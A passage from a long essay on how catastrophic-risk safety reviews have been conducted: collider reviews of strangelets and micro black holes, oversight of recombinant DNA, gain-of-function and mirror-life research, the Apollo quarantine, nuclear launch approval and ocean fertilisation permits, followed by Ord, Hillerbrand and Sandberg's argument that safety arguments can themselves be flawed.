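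The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet. Strangelets would be cold, loosely bound objects, while the debris of a collision is at least ten times too hot for them to condense easily. In one model, based on data from an older Brookhaven accelerator, a clump has to form by picking up particles one at a time. Each added proton or neutron makes the clump about 50 times rarer, and each unit of strangeness makes it about five times rarer again. A positively charged strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would then appear about once in 10<sup>43</sup> collisions. A negatively charged one would be rarer still because it would need more strange quarks.

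Another model, which treats the debris as a hot gas in equilibrium, predicts one such strangelet in about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> collisions. The two results differ by a factor of more than 10<sup>15</sup>, so neither is a precise estimate. Even the higher rate implies a chance of only about 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> over RHIC's lifetime. Both models also predict fewer strangelets at higher energies, which would make RHIC safer than machines that had already run without incident.

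The panel's best reply to worst-case reasoning was that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray bounds remove some evidence of safety but do not make a disaster more likely. If strangelets form only at the centre of collisions, we can learn nothing about them from the Moon's survival, but they are still just as hard to make. The panel added that no bound is possible if critics may assume physics as unfavourable as they like.

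This reply is sound, but it relies entirely on the theory, and physicists disagreed about how far the theory could be trusted. Dar and colleagues also found it very hard to imagine how RHIC could make a strangelet, yet they wrote that the question "cannot be settled theoretically with the tools at our disposal". In a commentary that Kent quotes, the physicists Glashow and Wilson complained that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough".

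The panel's arguments are only partly independent, although the panel described them as independent, so that several would have to be wrong at once. The arguments about stability and charge both use simplified models of the force between quarks, because nobody could calculate the properties of strange matter exactly, and a mistake in those models could weaken both arguments. The production argument relies more on measurements, but a mechanism that the models omit could still undermine it. The panel considered one such mechanism, called strangeness distillation, and gave reasons to think it does not operate at RHIC, but did not estimate the chance that another existed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later developed this worry into a general criticism of safety arguments.

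### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Dar and colleagues had warned in 1999 that their method gave much weaker assurance of safety at CERN. The LHC would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and cosmic rays that energetic are so rare that the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 50,000. For ten years of running, the method can only bound the risk of catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000. They advised improving the limits or relying more on theory.

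The LHC Safety Study Group, five of whose six members came from outside CERN, studied the question for CERN. Its 14-page report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), found no danger.

Meanwhile, black holes had become a more serious concern. Some theories propose that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, that make gravity much stronger over very short distances. If one of these theories is right, the LHC might create microscopic black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the physicists' 1999 assurances were therefore "substantially mistaken". RHIC was probably still too weak to create black holes, because each colliding pair of protons or neutrons has only about a fifth of the minimum energy these theories require.

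The 2003 group relied instead on Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are expected to lose energy and evaporate. A black hole small enough for the LHC to make should vanish in about 10<sup>−27</sup> seconds. Almost all physicists accept this prediction, but Stephen Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that appear to be invalid, and a few theorists had suggested that evaporation might not always happen. Giddings and Mangano therefore spent nine months working out what would happen if microscopic black holes did not evaporate, and published the results in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008).

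They found that the survival of the Earth and Sun was only partly reassuring. Most of these black holes would start with an electric charge, and charged objects lose energy as they pass through matter. The Earth would stop the lighter ones that cosmic rays produce and the Sun would stop the heavier ones, so both would have been destroyed long ago if such black holes were dangerous. But a neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. If a cosmic ray made one, it would collide with roughly one particle on its way through the Earth and fly out of the other side, and even the Sun could not stop it. The LHC might make one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold, the same loophole as in the strangelet case.

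Giddings and Mangano closed the gap with white dwarfs, the dense remnants of burnt-out stars, which can stop even fast neutral black holes. Their argument depends on the distance beyond which gravity has its normal strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was consumed. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs known to be over a billion years old. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges. With two extra dimensions, for example, a black hole might consume the Earth in tens of thousands of years, but would consume a white dwarf much sooner.

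They assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star, both of which make the danger look greater. They also checked the result against neutron stars, which are denser still. That check fails only if cosmic rays consist mainly of heavy nuclei and high-energy neutrinos from space are also missing or behave unexpectedly.

This was a better fix than Brookhaven had managed for strangelets. It still depends on theory, but mostly on well-tested theory about matter and gravity at larger distances. It does not assume that Hawking radiation is real, so it would hold even if black holes did not evaporate. However, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that, in the days before collisions were due to begin, Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of the objections of a critic named Plaga. The result also applies only to the energies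 they studied, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, had to redo the analysis for a proposed machine about seven times as powerful.

### How CERN approved the result

The black-hole study supported a wider report by the LHC Safety Assessment Group, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which updated the 2003 review. The report also used results from RHIC, a weaker collider that had run earlier, as evidence about the LHC. The particles produced at RHIC fitted simple models of hot matter in which strangelets are unlikely to form.

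CERN then sought an independent opinion on its safety review, a step that Brookhaven's review seems to have lacked. According to CERN's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the president of the CERN Council, the laboratory's governing body, asked its Scientific Policy Committee for this opinion. Five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined both documents. CERN Courier reports that all 20 members of the committee approved the panel's conclusion before the Council met. CERN published the report with a non-technical summary and announced before the first beam that the review had shown the LHC to be "perfectly safe".

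The second check could have been more independent of the first. Four of the safety group's five members worked at CERN, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, also co-wrote the black-hole study. The committee that checked the group's work advises CERN's Council, although its members come from outside the laboratory. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, John Ellis, another member of the group, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". People that sure of the answer may not look very hard for mistakes. Even so, the work for the 2008 review exposed a gap in the older cosmic-ray argument, and Giddings and Mangano found the astronomical evidence to fill it before the collider started.

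## Case record: pauses and permits in biology, spaceflight and the ocean

The collider panels had to say whether a machine was safe, and once they said yes, the laboratories went ahead. Other fields have used more options. Biologists have stopped work until they could agree on precautions, and governments have allowed risky projects only in certain laboratories, within certain limits or with a permit. The feared harm was usually less than the destruction of the Earth, but a few of these projects could have harmed people everywhere.

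### The halt on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

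By 1973 the technique was easy enough for many laboratories to use. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses.

The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The halt was easy to keep because few laboratories had much invested in the work, the people asking for restraint were leaders of the field, and they had already called for a meeting to decide what to do next.

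That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people attended, most of them scientists. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and filtered air. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying genes from the most dangerous microbes.

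The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines on this model in 1976. ORF Middle East, a research institute, credits Asilomar with influencing these guidelines and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. Any institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including projects that NIH does not fund, and a local committee reviews the experiments. NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, as the feared hazards did not appear. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research" (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

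The main criticism of Asilomar is that the scientists were regulating themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt. The organisers also kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. Defenders reply that hardly anyone else understood the danger, and that the scientists acted before any accident forced them to.

This is a good defence of the halt but a weaker one of how it ended, because by 1975 there was time to consult other people. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so a year later. Its council suspended Harvard's riskier experiments for several months while a board of residents studied the evidence, and the board then let the work proceed with extra conditions.

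Biologists could start with strict rules and relax them because they could learn from small, contained experiments. An early mistake would probably have infected a few laboratory workers, and everyone else could have learned from it. People deciding whether to launch a possibly irreversible AI process have no such chance to learn.

### Influenza and fifteen years of changing rules

The next major dispute began after the experiments were finished. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability is called gain-of-function research. H5N1 rarely spreads from person to person, but the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports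 that it was thought to kill about 60% of the people it infected. One estimate of the death rate among people infected with COVID-19 in the United States is 1.1%.

NIH had funded both projects, and the public argument started only when the teams were about to publish. Officials debated whether to withhold the details, although the altered viruses already existed. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year before resuming.

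The US government imposed a pause of its own in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories unrelated to the ferret experiments. In one, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handled anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead. The pause stopped federal funding for selected work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects it thought should stop.

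Supporters of the research argue that viruses will mutate anyway, so it is better to learn which mutations are dangerous while there is time to prepare vaccines. They also say that no safer experiment can prove that a wild virus could become capable of causing a pandemic. Opponents answer that an escaped virus could cause the pandemic the work is meant to prevent, and that universal vaccines and faster manufacturing would protect people without that risk.

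Some researchers doubt that a risk-benefit assessment could settle the matter, partly because so little is known about laboratory accidents. The Congressional Research Service notes that reporting rules vary and that no single repository collects all incidents. Others point out that people in many fields assess risks with incomplete data. This second argument is stronger here. Minor laboratory accidents happen often enough to be counted, so much of the missing information could be collected.

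The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a framework for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work. Other agencies were supposed to create similar procedures, but none did.

Critics objected to the secrecy of these reviews. The department did not publish its reviewers' assessments or say how many proposals, if any, researchers had withdrawn after referral. It said that confidentiality allows frank criticism. Publishing the details of a proposal could also reveal dangerous methods. But neither reason justifies withholding the number of refusals, which outsiders need in order to tell whether the reviewers ever rejected a proposal.

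People also disagreed about which experiments needed review. In an NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers inserted spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into the bat coronavirus WIV1 and found that the result could infect human cells. Some critics say this work should have fallen under the 2014 pause. Others reply that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. NIH both funded the work and decided whether it needed extra review. It reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the later framework applied.

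### The American rules of 2025 and 2026

In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. In May 2025 a new administration ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. That September, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for the new rules had passed and that NIH seemed to still be funding risky virology.

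The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a microbe more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines and recreating an extinct one. The policy allows funding for research that only might have such an outcome, but only after a new independent body confirms that the work is not banned.

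The procedure has several useful features:

- The review body has 90 days to advise the funding agency, or 30 in urgent cases, and its members must have no conflicts of interest.
- Researchers who think their work may have crossed the line must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.
- Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.
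- The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are too broad and will weaken the country's defences against outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's chief strategy officer, who would prefer to invest in safe facilities and training. The government replies that the policy does not ban the development of essential medical products. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear that vague wording will make it less clear what the government will fund.

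That worry seems justified. Whether a project is banned or only needs review depends on whether a dangerous result is a "substantial risk" or only a potential result. The policy defines a potential result as one that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. It gives no figures for any of these terms, so two careful reviewers could agree about the biology of an experiment and still disagree about whether the government may pay for it.

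The scientists who propose an experiment are the first to judge whether it needs review. The new body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that no review is needed. Even when it reviews a proposal and objects, the funding agency makes the final decision. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress, would give a board a binding vote on funding.

The funding ban also does not cover privately funded work. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, and it warns that restrictions could push work into the private sector or abroad. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require legislation. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the agencies issue their guidance and set up the review system, so the United States has now paused this research twice while working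 out how to review it.

### Mirror life

Scientists warned about mirror life before anyone could create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use almost exclusively left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution could not produce one, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, but chemists might eventually build one from scratch.

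Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets partly by shape. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants without meeting the usual defences, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. They could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, but some bacteria can live on simple chemicals that have no left- or right-handed form.

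In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones engineered not to escape, unless compelling evidence emerges that such life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed, whereas at Brookhaven critics had to find the faults in a safety argument after the laboratory had built its machine.

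The warning was more persuasive because some of its authors were giving up their own plans. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist and the paper's first author, had worked towards mirror cells. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says the authors do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

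Since then the main agreements have been voluntary, and no treaty deals specifically with mirror life. Think Global Health reports that researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement repeating the recommendation, but its contributors say self-restraint by scientists will not be enough. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to make mirror organisms. The American policy of July 2026 goes further. It bars federal money for creating mirror organisms by naming this as dangerous gain-of-function research.

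This much agreement has been fairly easy to reach because scientists would give up so little. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits from mirror bacteria beyond satisfying curiosity. Their main use would be to make mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and could make good drugs, but chemists can already make many of these without a living cell. Agreement is harder to reach on self-improving AI because its developers expect the dangerous step itself to bring most of the benefits.

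#### Where to stop

Scientists disagree more about the research that leads up to a mirror cell. Many think building a mirror ribosome is the step that needs the closest monitoring. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would speed up the manufacture of mirror drugs, but it would also supply one of the parts of a mirror organism that is hardest to make.

The biochemist Ting Zhu (2025), whose group is trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome, thinks hard limits on basic research would be premature. His group needed almost four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids and has worked on the ribosome since 2016 without finishing. A bacterium contains hundreds or thousands of different components. He adds that nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, and proposes making that a checkpoint. A mirror cell would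 be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to write rules after the checkpoint and would know more by then.

Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, is more cautious. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus), he argues that regulators should not set a limit just short of disaster, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. He also warns that researchers may already have crossed the possible limits by the time people feel ready to discuss them.

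Zhu's checkpoint is an event that people could recognise, but it gives enough warning only if governments can write rules faster than researchers can get from an ordinary cell to a mirror one. Zhu's account of the chemistry suggests a long interval, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, says that scientists might create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. But the United States is still revising its rules on altered viruses 15 years after the ferret experiments. An earlier checkpoint would block some useful research, but it would allow for such slow rule-making.

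In *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), John Evans and four colleagues propose a compromise in which people would assess exploratory research at a series of decision points before it went further. This would avoid both a ban and a single line that research could not cross.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, also questions the danger itself. He argues that the evidence for immune evasion is weak, since short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. WHO agrees that some treatments might work, but points out that nobody could treat every vulnerable species. Perrin's objections are a good reason to test mirror molecules on immune systems, but a weaker reason to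 build the organism. Researchers can run those tests without making anything alive, and the case for waiting is that they may be able to answer the question without the organism.

### The Apollo quarantine

Before the Moon landings, some scientists feared that astronauts might bring back lunar microbes that life on Earth had no defence against. Few of them thought this likely, since the Moon has no air and no liquid water on its surface, but nobody had examined a sample. NASA therefore planned a quarantine with a committee that included the government's health, agriculture and wildlife agencies. The crew would be isolated for 21 days after leaving the Moon. Scientists would study the rocks behind sealed barriers in a new laboratory in Houston and expose animals and plants to lunar material.

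The quarantine's weak point was the landing at sea. The safest course for everyone else would have been to leave the astronauts sealed in their capsule, lift it onto the recovery ship and connect it to the quarantine quarters. But NASA worried about a lifting accident and about keeping tired men in a hot capsule rolling in the waves. When Apollo 11 came down in the Pacific on 24 July 1969, a diver opened the hatch and threw in isolation suits, letting out air from a cabin that had contained lunar dust. The crew put on the suits, climbed into a raft, scrubbed down with disinfectant and flew by helicopter to the ship, where they entered a sealed trailer.

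The rest of the quarantine was stricter, and NASA released the crew on 10 August. NASA found no sign of life in the samples and dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14.

Three weeks of quarantine could not undo a release in the first few minutes. NASA defended its choice by arguing that lunar life was extremely improbable, whereas the danger to the crew was real. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how improbable lunar life was and how much harm it might have done. Suppose there had been a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a microbe that would kill 1% of the 3.6 billion people then alive. The expected toll would be 36 deaths, which is worse than the certain loss of a crew of three. If the chance had been one in a billion, NASA's choice would look sensible. These figures are only illustrations, and the quarantine planners had no agreed estimate of their own.

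The committee accepted NASA's change of plan. By then the government had committed to landing on the Moon before the end of the decade, and refusing would have meant delaying the mission or exposing the astronauts to a danger everyone could picture. The same could happen to any safety rule that burdens known people at a dramatic moment while its benefits are spread over everyone else.

### American approval of nuclear launches

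The US government has a much more exact procedure for launching nuclear material into space. Some spacecraft use the heat of decaying plutonium to make electricity, and a few designs use a fission reactor. In 1964 an American navigation satellite failed to reach orbit and its generator burned up, scattering about a kilogram of plutonium through the upper atmosphere. Engineers later designed generators to survive re-entry, and in 1977 a presidential directive set out who had to approve launches of nuclear material.

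The White House's *Presidential Memorandum on Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019) revised the procedure and added numerical guidelines that limit the probability of an accident according to the radiation dose it would give any member of the public.

| Dose to any member of the public | Highest probability of such an accident |
|---|---|
| 25 millirem to 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
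| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

For comparison, the average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, and the annual limit for American radiation workers is 5 rem. A dose of 25 rem would raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by a percentage point or two.

The memorandum also sorts launches into three tiers. The first covers small amounts of radioactive material, and the head of the agency sponsoring the mission can approve the launch. The second covers larger amounts and reactors. The agency head still decides, but a separate board first reviews the safety analysis. The third covers any launch that has at least a one-in-a-million chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem of radiation, or that carries highly enriched uranium, which could be used in a weapon. These launches need the President's approval, although the American Institute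 of Physics notes that the President has delegated the decision for non-defence missions to the White House science director, who may pass it back. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches in all three tiers.

The estimated probability therefore determines both whether a mission meets the guideline and who decides on it. A mission with a one-in-500,000 chance of a dose above 25 rem is well within the guideline, but it must still be decided at the highest level. Planners know in advance what they have to calculate and who will judge the result, which neither the Trinity physicists nor the Brookhaven panel knew.

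The review board is also an improvement. AIP reports that NASA used to assemble a new committee for each mission, but under the memorandum it had to create a permanent one. A permanent board can remember what earlier analyses got wrong. Its independence is open to question because NASA sponsors many of the missions the board reviews, but its members come from several agencies, and NASA cannot approve a mission in the highest tier by itself.

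The limits are not strict requirements, since the memorandum says only that planners and officials "should, as appropriate, seek to ensure" that missions meet them. The probabilities come from models, but engineers have useful evidence for those models because rockets fail fairly often and laboratories can burn, crush and drop fuel containers to test them. Nobody can gather equivalent evidence for an AI system that might escape human control, so the same numerical limits would not be meaningful for AI.

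### Permits for experiments in the ocean

Few international procedures control research, but the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, has produced one. In parts of the ocean, plankton grow slowly for lack of iron. Adding iron makes them bloom and absorb carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon sinks when they die. Scientists had tried this on a small scale for years. In 2007, the company Planktos announced plans to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits, and governments began to worry about damage to marine life.

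In 2008 the parties to the Protocol and to an older treaty, the London Convention, agreed that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that they intended to treat deployment, meaning fertilisation carried out for its own effects, as prohibited dumping. Two years later they adopted a framework for telling the two apart, which IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists among the main decisions. (The International Maritime Organization, or IMO, hosts the treaty meetings.)

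The framework has two stages. A national authority first asks whether the project is really science. The project should address a worthwhile question, undergo peer review and publish its results, and nobody should stand to make money directly from the experiment. If the project passes, the authority assesses the environmental risks, considering the site, the likely effects and the monitoring plans. It should also consult other countries the experiment might affect. The authority should approve the project only if the conditions of approval keep environmental harm as low as practicable.

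Governments agreed together on the questions in this procedure, but each government answers them for its own researchers, and no international body can overrule a permit. The resolutions of 2008 and 2010 are not legally binding, and some major countries, including the United States, have never joined the Protocol.

Two episodes show how much depends on national authorities. In January 2009 the German government held up an Indian-German iron experiment after its ship had sailed, ordered further assessments, and then let it proceed. In 2012 a company working with a Haida village spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada, hoping to increase salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The company had no permit, and the Canadian government opened an investigation only afterwards.

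In 2013 the parties tried to make the rules binding by amending the Protocol. Under the amendment, countries must not allow the listed kinds of marine geoengineering unless the list says that a permit is possible. The list so far contains only ocean fertilisation, and IMO says that permits may be given only for research. The amendment takes effect once two-thirds of the parties have accepted it. The United Kingdom was the first to do so, but the amendment was still not in force in 2025. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* reports that officials at that year's meeting again reminded governments that more acceptances were needed. IMO reports that the parties drew up a work plan to obtain them.

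Defenders of the procedure can fairly say that even a non-binding rule has given governments an agreed test and made commercial projects harder to justify. Separating research from deployment also suits ocean fertilisation, because researchers can study a small patch, which usually fades within weeks. The distinction would be less useful for recursive self-improvement, because the first full experiment might also be the launch.

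### The cases side by side

| Case | Standing or improvised | Numerical limit on risk | National or international | Could the decider say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Improvised, then standing | None | International halt, national rules | Yes, and some experiments remained off limits |
| US flu research pause, 2014–17 | Improvised | None | National | Yes, by withholding federal money |
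| US pathogen policy, 2026 | Standing | None | National | The funding agency can, but the review body only advises |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Mostly improvised | None | International appeals, some national rules | Funders can refuse to pay |
| Apollo quarantine | Created for one programme | None | National | In principle, but the committee gave way at splashdown |
| US nuclear launches, 2019 memorandum | Standing | Yes, by radiation dose | National | Yes, the agency head or the President |
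| Ocean fertilisation | Standing, but not yet binding | None | International test, national permits | Yes, the national authority |

Only the nuclear procedure has numerical limits on risk, and it also has the most accident data and physical tests behind it. In the other cases, officials had to rely on words such as "substantial" and "legitimate". A number would have made their decisions look more consistent, but they had little evidence to calculate one from.

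The power to refuse usually came from control over something the researchers needed, such as a grant, a rocket or permission to sail. It was weakest where they could get the same thing elsewhere, which is why private laboratories and foreign ships are often among the exceptions. It was also easier to stop or change plans early. Biologists gave up little when they stopped in 1974, and those who abandoned mirror cells half a century later had not yet built one. But the Apollo committee was asking NASA to change how it would recover three astronauts from the sea as the first Moon landing approached.

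## Probability theory and error rates: when the safety argument is itself wrong

Engineers who estimate the risk of launching plutonium can check their models against rockets that have exploded. Nobody has comparable data to test a claim that a collider has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, so the figure depends entirely on the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe assuming the report's argument is sound, not the overall probability. The chance that the argument is unsound may be much larger than the risk the report describes.

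### The formula

Let *X* stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and *A* for "the argument is sound". The sign ¬ means "not", and the vertical bar means "given that". The rules of probability then require that

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*) P(¬*A*)

- P(*X*) is the full probability of catastrophe, which is what a decision-maker needs to know.
- P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the figure in the report.
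- P(*A*) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(¬*A*) is the probability that it is flawed. The two add up to 1.
- P(*X*|¬*A*) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks solid, so they give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. They think catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and put that chance at one in a thousand too. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and catastrophe happens is almost exactly one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

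The same holds when experts call a disaster impossible, as Bethe did when he insisted that igniting the atmosphere was not a matter of probabilities. Their claim sets P(*X*|*A*) to zero but leaves the second half of the formula unchanged. For ordinary risks the correction hardly matters, because adding one in a million to a 10% chance barely changes it.

### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can go wrong in three places. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to a particular problem. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, someone has to decide which planets to include and what positions and speeds to give them. The calculation then turns the model into a number. Theories and models need not be perfectly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. If *T* and *M* mean that the theory and the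 model are adequate, and *C* that the calculation is correct, then

P(*A*) = P(*T*) P(*M*|*T*) P(*C*)

This assumes that a slip in the calculation is equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate.

Calculation errors can be simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Other errors are harder to notice. A mistake in a widely used search routine in the programming language Java stayed hidden for nine years because it caused trouble only with very large lists. Hidden errors like this are more worrying for catastrophic risks, where the calculation concerns extreme conditions that nobody has tried.

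The best-known model error involved Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but it yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord and colleagues give the usual explanation, that the designers understood the theory but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, the most common form of lithium, and that this reaction supplied most of the energy.

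That explanation is probably wrong, and Bates and Chadwick (2024), both of Los Alamos, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Modern Los Alamos computer codes show that lithium-7 did not add very much to the yield, and a colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with that lab's own codes. The designers did know little about lithium-7. The estimated size of the key reaction changed by a factor of more than six between March and July 1954. But this uncertainty does not explain why the yield was twice as large as expected. Bates and Chadwick can only guess at the real cause, perhaps poor data on how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, and they think nobody may ever fully understand it.

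Ord and colleagues' example of a theory error comes from the physicist Lord Kelvin, who calculated the age of the Earth from the rate at which it loses heat. He got between 24 million and 400 million years, while the true age is about 4.5 billion. Ord and colleagues blame the fact that nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. But as American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) explains, adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation would hardly have changed his answer. His mistake was a model error, because he treated the Earth as rigid. His former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895 that slowly churning rock brings up heat from great depths and can keep the surface losing heat quickly for billions of years. Kelvin did make a theory error about the Sun. Nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion, so he thought the Sun could shine for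 at most 100 million years.

So Ord and colleagues seem to have misdiagnosed two of their main examples. Their formula still holds, because it requires only that serious arguments sometimes fail, and these did. But the threefold split loses some of its value for estimating probabilities. If physicists cannot say 70 years later which part of the Castle Bravo prediction failed, a reviewer is unlikely to assign accurate probabilities to each part beforehand. The split is more useful as a checklist, because people who check only the arithmetic will not notice if the theory is wrong.

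### How often arguments fail

Nobody has measured how often reviews of catastrophic risk contain serious errors, because there have been too few reviews. Ord and colleagues instead use error rates from other work, and newer studies have provided more of these rates.

#### Retractions

When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers to stop relying on it. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, whom Ord and colleagues cite, found that journals had retracted 6.3 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. They estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The raw rate has since risen about tenfold. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or about 60 in every 100,000.

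These figures are a poor guide to how often risk reports are wrong. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found retraction rates from about 4 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 per 10,000 at Hindawi, and attributes such gaps partly to how willing publishers are to act. Ord and colleagues believed that most retractions were due to honest mistakes. But Fang, Steen and Casadevall later studied 2,047 retractions and attributed 67% to misconduct and only about a fifth to mistakes, according to Popular Science's *Most Retracted Scientific Papers Are Pulled Due To Fraud*. A safety panel is unlikely to invent data, so in that respect the retraction rate is too high an estimate of its errors. But journals never retract most flawed papers, so the estimate is probably much too low overall.

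#### Slips in calculation

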